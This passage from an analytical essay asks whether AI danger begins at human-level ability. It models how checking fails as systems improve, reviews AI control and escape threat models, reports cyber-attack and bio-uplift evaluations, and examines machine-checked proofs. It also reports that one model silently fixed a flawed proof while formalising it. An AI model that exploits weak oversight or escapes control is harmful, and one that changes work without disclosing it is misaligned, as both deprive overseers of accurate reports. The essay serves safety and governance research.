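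The gorilla comparison shows why relative ability could matter more than absolute ability. Gorillas presumably didn't become less clever, but they lost control of their future because humans became much cleverer than they were. This didn't require hostility, since people often harm gorillas while pursuing other aims, such as clearing land for farms.

Russell's comparison between humans and gorillas is less helpful for deciding where the danger starts. The gap between the two species is enormous, and early humans who were only slightly cleverer than gorillas had little power over them. That power came much later, with weapons, farming and large societies. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry about systems far beyond human ability, but weak evidence about a system that has only just passed the best person. Good's definition has the same limitation, because his machine must *far* surpass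 everyone.

Gorillas also had no part in designing humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and can test it before releasing it. This difference matters to Russell. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that he sees the central challenge as making machines' objectives match human values, and doesn't consider intelligence itself the problem. He still wants developers to stop trying to create artificial general intelligence. In an endorsement of Aguirre's essay on the website Keep the Future Human, he calls creating it "suicidal" and writes that people can get the benefits they want without it.

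### Why Aguirre would stop at human level

Aguirre concedes that general AI at the level of a human expert "could be manageable", even if it acts on its own. He reasons that the world already contains many very clever people with their own plans, and that society more or less manages them. He expects such AI to cause great disruption, but he doesn't claim that people would lose control as soon as it arrived.

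Aguirre wants to stop there because he thinks AI wouldn't stay at that level for long. Developers would keep competing for profit and power, and their customers would need to keep up. Most importantly, AGI could design improved versions of itself, as in Good's argument. Aguirre thinks people might still halt this process if only a few parties had AGI and felt no pressure to race, but that halting it would be nearly impossible once many parties had highly autonomous AGI. On this reasoning, human-level AI is dangerous mainly because it would lead to more capable AI.

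He then argues that people could not control what comes after. He asks the reader to imagine running a large company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. In one working day, the staff would do a hundred days of work, or about twenty working weeks. Any instruction given on Monday morning would be months out of date by Tuesday. This is an argument about speed, since the employees need not be cleverer than their boss. A fast enough system could cause the same problem while being worse than the best human at every task.

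For superintelligence he uses a more extreme comparison, a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the two differ so much in speed and range of action that the word "control" would not apply. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In his rough version, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. For example, a thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off cannot cool a house in a heatwave.

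Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he admits in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. Ashby's law is also less demanding than his version suggests. General Motors' shareholders have far fewer levers than the company has ways to vary, and most could not design a gearbox, but together they can replace the board. They only need enough levers to control the outcomes that matter to them. Chin and colleagues state the requirement in this more limited way, defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A controller then has enough variety if it can deal with whatever gets in the way of its goals.

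This version still supports a relative threshold, but not one at peak human ability. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group may control a situation in which another has lost control. A hospital may be unable to manage a scheduling system that the developer could easily fix, and a brilliant engineer somewhere else is no help to the hospital that night. They conclude that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI that is "far below the level of superintelligence".

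### The last human expert

The best argument that danger changes once a system exceeds *every* human concerns the last person who is still better than the machine.

Imagine an AI system that designs bridges better than all but one of the world's engineers. She can do three things about it that nobody else can do as well:

1. She can read a design and notice that one of the supports is too thin. This is oversight, which means checking what a system does and judging whether it is right.
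2. She can repair the design, or tell the developers what to change. This is part of correction, which also includes stopping or withdrawing a system after somebody finds a fault.
3. If the system turns out to be untrustworthy, she can design the bridges instead, and the public loses nothing in quality. This is competition, in the sense of people holding their own against AI systems.

Then an update makes the system better than she is. She may now miss the thin support because she can't follow the system's reasoning, and her repairs may make a design worse. Switching the system off would mean worse bridges, so its owners have a reason to keep it on. She loses all three fallbacks at once because each depended on her being better than the system. No replacement can restore them, since nobody in the world is better than she is.

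Once AI exceeds peak human ability, someone who finds that oversight is failing can no longer find a better checker, which is a real argument for treating that level as special.

But the three fallbacks don't disappear as completely as this suggests. An engineer who is slightly worse than a designer can still catch most of the designer's mistakes, just as editors catch errors in books they could not have written. People also built good bridges before the system existed, and could do so again. The loss is gradual in each case, and for a single task it may not matter much. Chess tournaments, for example, continued after computers surpassed the best human players.

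The argument is stronger when a system exceeds everyone at nearly everything, including managing AI, because people could not then make up for weakness in one field with strength in another. It is also stronger when people have to rely on a system many times and even one serious failure would be unacceptable.

### A toy model of repeated checks

Aguirre points out, in a note about why AI agents struggled with long tasks, that small chances of error compound over many steps. A worker who is 97% reliable at each step will complete a twenty-step task only about half the time if every step has to go right. The same arithmetic applies to people who check AI.

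In a toy model that leaves out nearly everything except repetition, a system produces work containing a dangerous flaw, and a person checks it. The checker wins by catching the flaw. Both have Elo ratings, and the gap between the ratings gives the checker's chance of winning, p, as in chess.

If the contests are independent, the chance of getting through N of them without a failure is p^N. The table shows what happens over 100 contests.

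| Checker's lead in Elo points | Chance of winning one contest | Chance of no failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,200 | 99.9% | 90% |
| about 800 | 99% | 37% |
| about 510 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 76% | about one in a trillion |
| 0 (parity) | 50% | practically zero |

Between the first row and the third, the checker's reliability in a single contest falls only from 99.9% to 95%, but its chance of getting through 100 contests without a failure falls from 90% to less than 1%. Defenders of the human-level line were looking for this kind of threshold, where safety falls steeply even though ability changes smoothly and nothing changes in kind.

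The steep rise in the chance of failure ends long before the system catches up with the checker, which is a problem for those who argue that danger changes once AI exceeds every human. By the time the two are equal, failure has been almost certain for hundreds of points, and nothing further changes as the system overtakes the checker.

Chess ratings can illustrate how far below human level the fall could be. A checker as strong as Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 would have at least a 90% chance of winning 100 contests in a row only against a system rated about 1680 or lower, which is between an average player and a professional. Against a system at the professional level of 2200, he would win about 98% of single contests but have only a 14% chance of winning 100 in a row. These ratings are only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the gaps that matter in checking AI are similar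 to the gaps in chess.

Where the fall occurs also depends on how often people rely on the check. To have an even chance of getting through 100 contests without a failure, the checker needs a lead of about 860 points. For 1,000 contests it needs about 1,260, and each further tenfold increase adds roughly 400 points. A million contests require a lead of about 2,460, more than the rating gap between a chess beginner and Carlsen.

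*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same mathematics. It applies the Elo formula to a contest between a "Guard", who tries to maintain control, and a "Houdini", who tries to escape it, and it multiplies the chances of success when control depends on several steps. It also covers the case where such episodes recur at regular intervals and one failure means losing control for good. The chance of still having control then shrinks exponentially, so it has a half-life. With one episode a day and a 1% risk of failure each time, the half-life is 69 days. Cutting the risk to 0.1% extends it to nearly two years.

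### What the model assumes

The model assumes that contests are independent, and they may not be. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink. In an extreme case, one system in a hundred always gets its flaws past the checker and the other ninety-nine never do. The checker still wins 99% of contests on average, but someone who relies on a single system for 100 contests has a 99% chance of no failure, compared with 37% if the contests were independent. Dependence can also make failure more likely, for example if a long run of successes makes the checker careless.

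It also assumes that every contest is dangerous, but most of what an AI system produces could not cause a disaster. If only one piece of work in a thousand could, then 100 dangerous contests correspond to 100,000 pieces of work. That would be a lot for one office, but a system with millions of users would produce it quickly.

The model's most important assumption is that a single failure is enough to cause disaster. People normally survive mistakes, notice them and do better next time. A checker who is 95% reliable will miss about five flaws in 100. If lasting damage required more than ten misses, that checker would avoid it about 99% of the time, and the table's third row would look almost reassuring instead of alarming. The model therefore matters most for failures that people cannot undo, such as a system copying itself to computers its owners don't control. People can tolerate a much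 smaller lead for ordinary errors.

With these qualifications, the model supports a relative threshold below human level. A law that forbids only systems that match or exceed the best humans would apply too late to prevent irreversible failures. Its drafters would need a safety margin between the legal limit and the level at which they expect serious harm.

### Whether checkers can make up the difference

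A good reply from defenders of a line at human level is that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes less than a minute. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without being able to invent it.

If checking is easier than doing, the model can include this as a bonus for the checker. With a bonus of 1,200 points, a checker who only equals the system in ability still wins 99.9% of contests. Safety would then begin to fall around human level, where the defenders wanted it to, but only because the bonus happened to match the lead that 100 contests require. With a bonus of 2,000 points, people could safely check systems well beyond the best human, so a line at human level would be needlessly strict, whereas with no bonus it would be far too lenient.

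The bonus also varies with the task, and it can be negative. Someone who hides a flaw in a large computer program needs only one good hiding place, while the checker has to search everywhere. When Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in four simulated oversight games, their estimates of the checker's success ranged from about 9% to 52% for the same 400-point disadvantage in general ability. (The highest figure comes from a game in which a judge who guessed would be right half the time.)

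Checkers can also work in teams. If three people each catch 95% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same flaw only once in 8,000 times. Their chance of getting through 100 contests is about 99%, compared with 0.6% for one of them alone. Such a large gain from fairly ordinary people is one reason to compare a system with humanity working together instead of with the best individual.

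Adding people to a team helps only if at least one of them can see the problem, and experts who went to the same universities and read the same textbooks tend to overlook the same things. If 1% of a system's flaws are invisible to every human, a team of any size will catch at most 99% of them, and its chance of catching 100 in a row is at most 37%. A system that exceeds every human is more likely to produce such flaws, accidentally or deliberately, so the point at which AI surpasses the last human expert matters even when people work in teams.

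Better tools might reveal some of the flaws that people miss. Engineers already use software to test designs they could not check by hand. But the most powerful tools are likely to be other AI systems, and their users will have to decide how far to trust them.

### Too few experts to go round

Checking a system's most advanced work also depends on the best experts being available. Suppose 200 people in the world can judge that work in some field, and each can examine ten pieces a day, for a total of 2,000. If a developer runs a million copies of the system and each produces one piece a day, the experts can examine 0.2% of the work. Checking a random sample would give them a good estimate of how often the system goes wrong. But if a single piece contains a flaw whose effects nobody can undo, there is a 99.8% chance that the experts won't examine that piece.

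Less skilled people will check most of the rest, if anyone does. In the toy model, replacing Carlsen with an ordinary professional rated 2200 lowers the checker's rating by 682 points. For a 90% chance of no failure in 100 contests, the system could then be rated no higher than about 1000, only a little above a beginner.

The scarcity of experts is therefore a serious problem for any rule that refers to "every human". A system can be worse than the best expert in the world and still be better than everyone its owner can hire to check it. If the better checkers are busy, the owner of a failing system has no one else to turn to, even though the system has not yet surpassed every human.

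## The case that danger depends on particular capabilities, whatever the human level

A burglar who can pick locks threatens houses even if he can't cook or play chess. People who tie danger to particular capabilities think about AI in much the same way. For each kind of harm, they ask which abilities it requires and whether a system has them. They compare the system with people only when that helps answer these questions.

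### Human level as a stand-in

On this view, "human level" is a rough stand-in for several thresholds that matter more: the points at which AI could seize power from people, replace most workers, or greatly speed up research. An AI that matched people at everything would probably be past some of these. But none of them requires every human ability, so an AI could pass any of them while still worse than people at some things. For example, AI that could do 80% of jobs would transform an economy even if it never learned to do the rest.

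While AI was worse than people at nearly everything, human-level performance was a good stand-in for the capability thresholds that mattered, since a system below human level was also below all of them. It works less well as AI improves, because some abilities improve much faster than others. As systems get closer to the thresholds, evaluators need to know where each one is.

AI can also reach a result without the skills that people use to reach it. The first chess programs to beat the best grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, and won by examining far more moves. Go programs that could beat the best players had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once somebody had found it. Before these programs existed, an expert could reasonably have thought that nobody with such a weakness would become champion. A list of things that AI still can't do is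 therefore reassuring only if the harm requires one of them.

The LessWrong post *taboo human level intelligence* warns that the phrase "human-level" may lead people to think that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling AI "superhuman" when it cannot feel joy, fear or love. But she agrees that people urgently need to govern powerful, unreliable AI in infrastructure and defence, and she thinks the case for doing so doesn't depend on calling it superhuman. Some of those systems might be dangerous because they perform worse than people. For example, a program that misreads radar more often than a trained operator does could start a war.

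### No single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that intelligence has a single scale on which anyone could mark the human level. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them against each other.

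Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose a system scores 90 at programming and 30 at judging people's motives, while a trained professional scores 60 at both. If both skills count equally, the system averages 60 and is at human level. If programming gets 60% of the weight, the system scores 66 and is above human level, but if programming gets 40%, it scores 54 and is below.

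Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and failings that rarely occur together in a person. An image classifier may recognise objects reliably in a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people but which nobody takes as evidence that humans lack intelligence. Critics have used the classifiers' errors as evidence that these systems understand nothing. A ridiculous mistake is weak evidence that a system is harmless, just as a high IQ test score is weak evidence that it has broad abilities.

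They expect AI to acquire a broad range of abilities without ever having a humanlike mix of them. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is coming may get no warning.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), calling "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He compares the idea of a ladder of intelligence to the old view of evolution, which put humans on the top rung. Squirrels can remember where they hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't rank them above or below people. Kelly also doubts that one machine could excel at everything, because he thinks engineers always have to trade one strength against another. General-purpose language models have weakened that argument by improving at programming, mathematics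 and biology together.

Neither essay refutes every definition of superhuman AI. A system that scored 70 at both skills in the example above would beat the professional under any weighting, so a definition that requires AI to exceed everyone at *every* task needs no weights. Drafters who soften this to "nearly every task" have to decide how to count tasks, which requires weights again.

The lack of a single scale also doesn't make AI safe. Kelly points out that after two centuries of industrial machinery, no machine can beat an average person at every physical task. A tank is dangerous even though it can't thread a needle or climb a ladder.

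### Harmless systems above the line

A rule against every system that outperforms the best human would prohibit chess engines, which harm nobody. It would also prohibit AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any unaided person could. Researchers used a related version to help design 92 antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19, and tested them all in the laboratory.

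AlphaFold2, however, is less clearly harmless than a chess engine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes protein-structure prediction among the biological design tools that could help make a pathogen more dangerous. Whether AlphaFold2 is dangerous depends on its user's other resources and skills, and very little on the fact that it outperforms human biochemists.

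The proposals described earlier apply only to AI with a broad range of abilities, so they would exempt both systems. But they would also exempt narrow systems that are dangerous. A program that did nothing but break into hospital computers, for example, would be exempt because it would be about as narrow as a chess engine.

### Dangerous systems below it

A system may be dangerous because of how many people it helps, even if experts would learn nothing from it. Suppose that in one year ten skilled criminals each attempt a computer attack and half of them succeed, while 10,000 unskilled criminals also try and only one succeeds. Now consider two AI systems:

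- The first is better than any human hacker, but only the ten skilled criminals can get it. It raises their success rate from 50% to 60%, which adds one successful attack.
- The second is worse than an ordinary professional, but anyone can use it. It raises the unskilled criminals' success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, which adds 99 successful attacks.

A ban on superhuman hacking systems would stop the first and allow the second, which does 99 times as much harm.

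Biology is the usual real-world example. A system could help a novice make a weapon without knowing anything a specialist doesn't. A model meets the lower of the two biological thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, even if it can't outdo an expert.

So far, AI's scores on biology tests have been a poor guide to how much it helps people. Anterola and colleagues report that experts score about 22% on a virology test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 30% in 2024, GPT-5 about 41% in 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52% in April 2026. Yet in February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 people, using AI models from mid-2025, that found no significant difference on its primary endpoint between people with and without AI help. An earlier study by RAND, an American research organisation,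 found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with AI and without it.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, got less reassuring results in trials that measured how much AI improved written laboratory protocols. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, just short of the twofold threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so the differences between models may be due to chance.

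Anterola and colleagues explain the gap between knowledge and results by dividing an attack into stages that must all succeed. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first stage, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on, then

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting the planning right and a 0.1% chance of getting all the practical work right. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.001, or 0.05%. Perfect advice about planning could only double this. Help that made the practical work ten times as likely to succeed would raise it tenfold, but practical skill is harder to pass on in writing.

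A system can therefore score above expert level on a biology test and still add little danger, which supports the case against a human-level line. But the trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If 5% of people would succeed at a task without help, a group of 76 would have about four successes. AI help that doubled the rate would produce about eight, and a difference of four could easily be chance. The models in the trial were also older than those now in use. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory robots and better design tools are making the practical stages easier, so they regard the protection those stages provide as temporary.

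### A simulated network attack

Evidence from computer security is more alarming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The table shows results that Anterola and colleagues collected from AISI and OpenAI.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.7 (with less computing power) | 0 of 10 |
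| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

AISI had earlier reported three full completions in ten attempts for Mythos Preview, and the table gives its later result. With only ten attempts, the success rates are very uncertain. Two successes could reflect a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. A simulation is also easier to attack in some ways than a real company, so these rates can't be used to predict how often a criminal would succeed.

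Even so, no model released before April 2026 had completed the attack, and two released that month did. This matters whether or not Mythos Preview is a better hacker than the best human. The change could have come from a small gain in ability, because gains at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98.4% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from about 19% to about 60%.

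Thresholds for particular capabilities have measurement problems too. Success in the simulation increases with the computing power a model is allowed to use, and AISI's researchers had not found a point where the gains stopped. A model that fails all ten attempts under one computing limit may succeed under a higher one. Anterola and colleagues therefore want any threshold to specify the computing limit as well as the test.

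### Power and access

A capable system can do little harm if it has no way to act on the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* around this point, focusing more on the power and access AI systems have than on their intelligence. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. Under their approach, a mediocre program in charge of a power station would deserve more attention than a brilliant one that could only answer a historian's questions.

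People decide how much access to give a system, so under this approach they can regulate access without measuring intelligence. But some systems can obtain access that nobody gave them. A model that can break into a company's network can use its ability to gain power. The brilliant program is safe only as long as it cannot do this, so hacking ability matters even to people who care mainly about access.

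*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI merely a new tool. The objection is fair, since a technology can spread slowly and still become hard to control. But it doesn't show that control becomes hard at human level.

Strategy is another candidate for the capability that matters most. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post about "strategically superhuman agents", treats superhuman strategic ability as far more important than the thresholds people usually discuss. This threshold concerns a particular capability but is still defined by comparison with humans, which makes sense because a strategist succeeds by outmanoeuvring opponents, and the opponents would be people. The comparison is less relevant to a capability like making poisons, which doesn't require outthinking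 anyone.

### Thresholds based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose setting thresholds for misuse by the harm that a model would be expected to add. They use the same kind of reasoning as the example of the two hacking systems. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. They do this once with AI and once without it, subtract, and add up the differences for all types of attack. If each successful attack in the earlier example did $1 million of damage, the superhuman system would add $1 million of harm a year and the mediocre one $99 million.

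They then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and alter it, because users can then remove its safeguards. A model can therefore be above the threshold when the public can use it, even if it is below the threshold when used only inside the company that built it.

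For cyber attacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion if anyone could use it. Their reference point is $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on catastrophic AI risk. To stay below it, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring.

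About 73% of the added harm in this calculation comes from less skilled attackers using methods such as phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into revealing passwords. If that is right, a rule aimed only at superhuman hacking would miss most of the added harm. But Anterola and colleagues chose most of their inputs themselves, and they say the large share from less skilled attackers is a modelling choice. They also leave out how AI helps defenders. If that help cancelled all the added harm from less skilled attackers, about $18 billion of harm would remain. Their conclusion that the added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, which would lower the total to about $14 billion, but it still depends on their guesses about how much AI helps attackers.

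Perhaps because of this uncertainty, they base their proposed limit for cyber attacks on a test rather than a dollar amount. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack was distinguishable from zero on a fixed computing budget. One success would meet this condition, since a model that has completed the attack once can't have a success rate of zero. The estimate of harm explains why the test matters.

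They could not set a comparable limit for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost no record to check the estimates against, and no single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for models to improve and has independent support. For automated AI research, they abandon expected harm and propose a limit based on how much a model speeds up AI progress. Expected harm is the right quantity to care about, but regulators can currently estimate it only roughly for one danger and hardly at all for another that may be worse.

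### Dangers missing from the list

Defenders of a general limit can reasonably reply that a list of dangerous capabilities covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and that a limit on overall ability could also stop systems with unforeseen dangers.

A complete list is hard to write. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts on estimating AI risk, contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify most of the ways a system may fail. They cannot do this for a general-purpose AI system. Any set of scenarios will cover only part of the risk, so many current estimates may be lower bounds, but a regulator needs an upper bound to set a safety threshold. The known scenarios are incomplete even in computer security, and for loss of control over AI there are no past cases to draw on.

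Lists can also omit well-known dangers. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy described cyber attacks as a potentially serious risk but set no definite threshold for them, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack. According to Anterola and colleagues, this activated no protocol because the policy had no cyber threshold.

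Whether a general limit would do better depends largely on whether AI's abilities improve together. Jackson and colleagues think they tend to. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. If abilities do improve together, overall ability is a useful warning of dangers that nobody has tested for. But if AI is as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, overall ability is a poor warning, because a system could be mediocre overall and exceptional at something dangerous.

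The results above partly support both. Scores on the virology test and the network attack, two very different kinds of work, both rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. But abilities that seem closely related can also improve at different rates. One outside analysis put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing programs that exploit security flaws, while its lead in finding the flaws was less clear. Overall ability therefore seems to be a reasonable sign that new dangers are becoming more likely, but a poor guide to which will come first or when.

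A general limit covers unforeseen dangers, but only in systems that exceed it. None of the models in the table matched the best people in every area, so a ban on AI at peak human ability would have allowed all of them, including the two that completed the attack. A lower limit would cover more such dangers, foreseen or not, but it would also ban more systems that would never have hurt anyone.

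## Whether people can supervise work that no person could do

A law that limits AI, whether in general or only in particular capabilities, will still leave powerful systems in use, and someone will have to supervise them. Defenders of a human-level line expect supervision to fail when a system surpasses the best human. It might instead weaken steadily as the system becomes more capable, with no sudden change at that point.

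An experiment could in principle show whether supervision drops suddenly when a system matches its supervisor's ability or weakens steadily as the system improves. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of a system's faults while she is clearly better than it at the task. If supervision drops suddenly at parity, she might still catch 85% when she is barely ahead and only 40% when she is barely behind. If it weakens steadily, those figures might be 71% and 69%. She could eventually catch almost nothing in both cases, but only a sudden drop would make parity a natural boundary.

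Researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, developing methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems. Many of these methods rely on work being easier to check than to do, and the difference in difficulty can be far larger than in the earlier example of factoring 8,051.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

Suppose a machine outputs two 20-digit primes as the factors of a 40-digit number. Finding them by trying one divisor after another could take 10^20 divisions, or about 3,000 years for a computer doing a billion divisions a second. To check the machine's answer, a person only has to multiply the two factors, which takes 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition, and is tedious but possible with pencil and paper.

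The advantage grows with the size of the problem. If each factor has 30 digits instead of 20, trying every divisor takes ten billion times as long, while the check goes from 400 single-digit multiplications to 900. Mathematicians know much faster ways to factorise, but every publicly known method would take ordinary computers far too long on numbers with many hundreds of digits, and multiplying the factors to check an answer is still easy at that size.

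People could easily supervise a machine that was superhuman at factorising, because they could check each answer by multiplying the factors and comparing the result with the original number. They would not need to understand the machine's method or trust its motives.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is harder to check, because the reader has to follow every step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a proof that goes wrong. The theorem is that

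p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that this can't be negative because neither factor is. A reader can catch the mistake by trying x = 0, since the original expression gives 1 and the factorised one gives −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true all along, but the proof was wrong.

No reader can count on catching every error in a proof hundreds of pages long. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. OpenAI first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

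Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the accepted axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People then need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which can be far less work than checking the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, with a 249-page manuscript and, as Quartz (2026) reported, Lean proofs that left no step unverified. A reader who trusts Lean can verify these results by checking the formal statements and the definitions they use, without following every proof.

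### The 722 manuscripts

A much larger test began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems and fall into 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

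OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

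Together, that makes 17 of the 722, or about 2.4%. Zvi takes the small number of errors as a sign that the model checks its own work well, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find its mistakes. This is reasonable for gross errors, because somebody would probably have noticed by now if most of the proofs were nonsense. But the low count is weaker evidence about subtle errors, since experts usually need months or years to review a major result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

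Mathematicians will also miss errors in papers they cannot read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The article also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" when asked. That verdict is weak evidence, because a checker that cannot follow a proof can wrongly reject it as easily as wrongly accept it.

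The manuscripts are among the few cases where people are trying to check work that no person had managed to do. So far, how well people can check a proof seems to depend more on whether it comes with a formal version than on how far the model has surpassed mathematicians.

### What a machine check leaves open

A successful check in Lean shows that a theorem is true, but not that the written proof is right. When Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty factorisation above to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version, the model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the code had passed would wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

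They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The model took about 88 hours to develop its solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. One step in the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives (its rates of change, the rates of change of those, and so on) using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest statement in the Lean code uses m + 5. This result is weaker because it assumes more, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ from those in the paper.

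Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code. But a mathematician who wants to learn why it's true, or to use one of the intermediate results, still has to check the paper.

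The mismatch could matter more outside mathematics. If an engineer asks for proof that a program is safe and the machine proves a slightly different statement, the check will succeed but the program may still fail. Bastounis and colleagues show that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language, and that in the worst case this is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. People therefore cannot expect to replace careful human readers completely with software, though a worst-case result doesn't mean that such readers will usually get a translation wrong.

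People have to wait for some results to be checked. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Reading it once, at ten pages a day, would take nearly four months.

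### Long plans and late results

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Suppose an AI system gives a company a plan with 200 steps, and a manager checks each step separately. One step lets a contractor's software read the company's passwords, and another lets it send files to an outside server. Each step could be sensible on its own, but together they let the contractor steal every password. The plan contains 19,900 pairs of steps and over 1.3 million groups of three, so the manager cannot examine every combination.

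Researchers have tried training systems with feedback on each intermediate step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of work on AI agents, notes that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and programming. A step in a calculation is often clearly right or wrong, but a step in an open-ended business plan may look right until its consequences appear.

Advice is also hard to check when its results come late. Suppose an AI designs a building to survive an earthquake of a size that occurs about once a century. The chance that no such earthquake happens in the first ten years is about 90% (0.99^10), so a good design and a terrible one will probably have identical records after a decade. If the developer trains the system on people's early reactions, it will learn to produce designs that look safe but may not be.

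People can sometimes test work early instead of waiting to see how it turns out. Engineers, for example, put models of buildings on shaking tables to simulate earthquakes. The supervisor then has to decide whether the test resembles the real event closely enough, which may itself require expert judgement. It is harder to think of a comparable test for advice on foreign policy.

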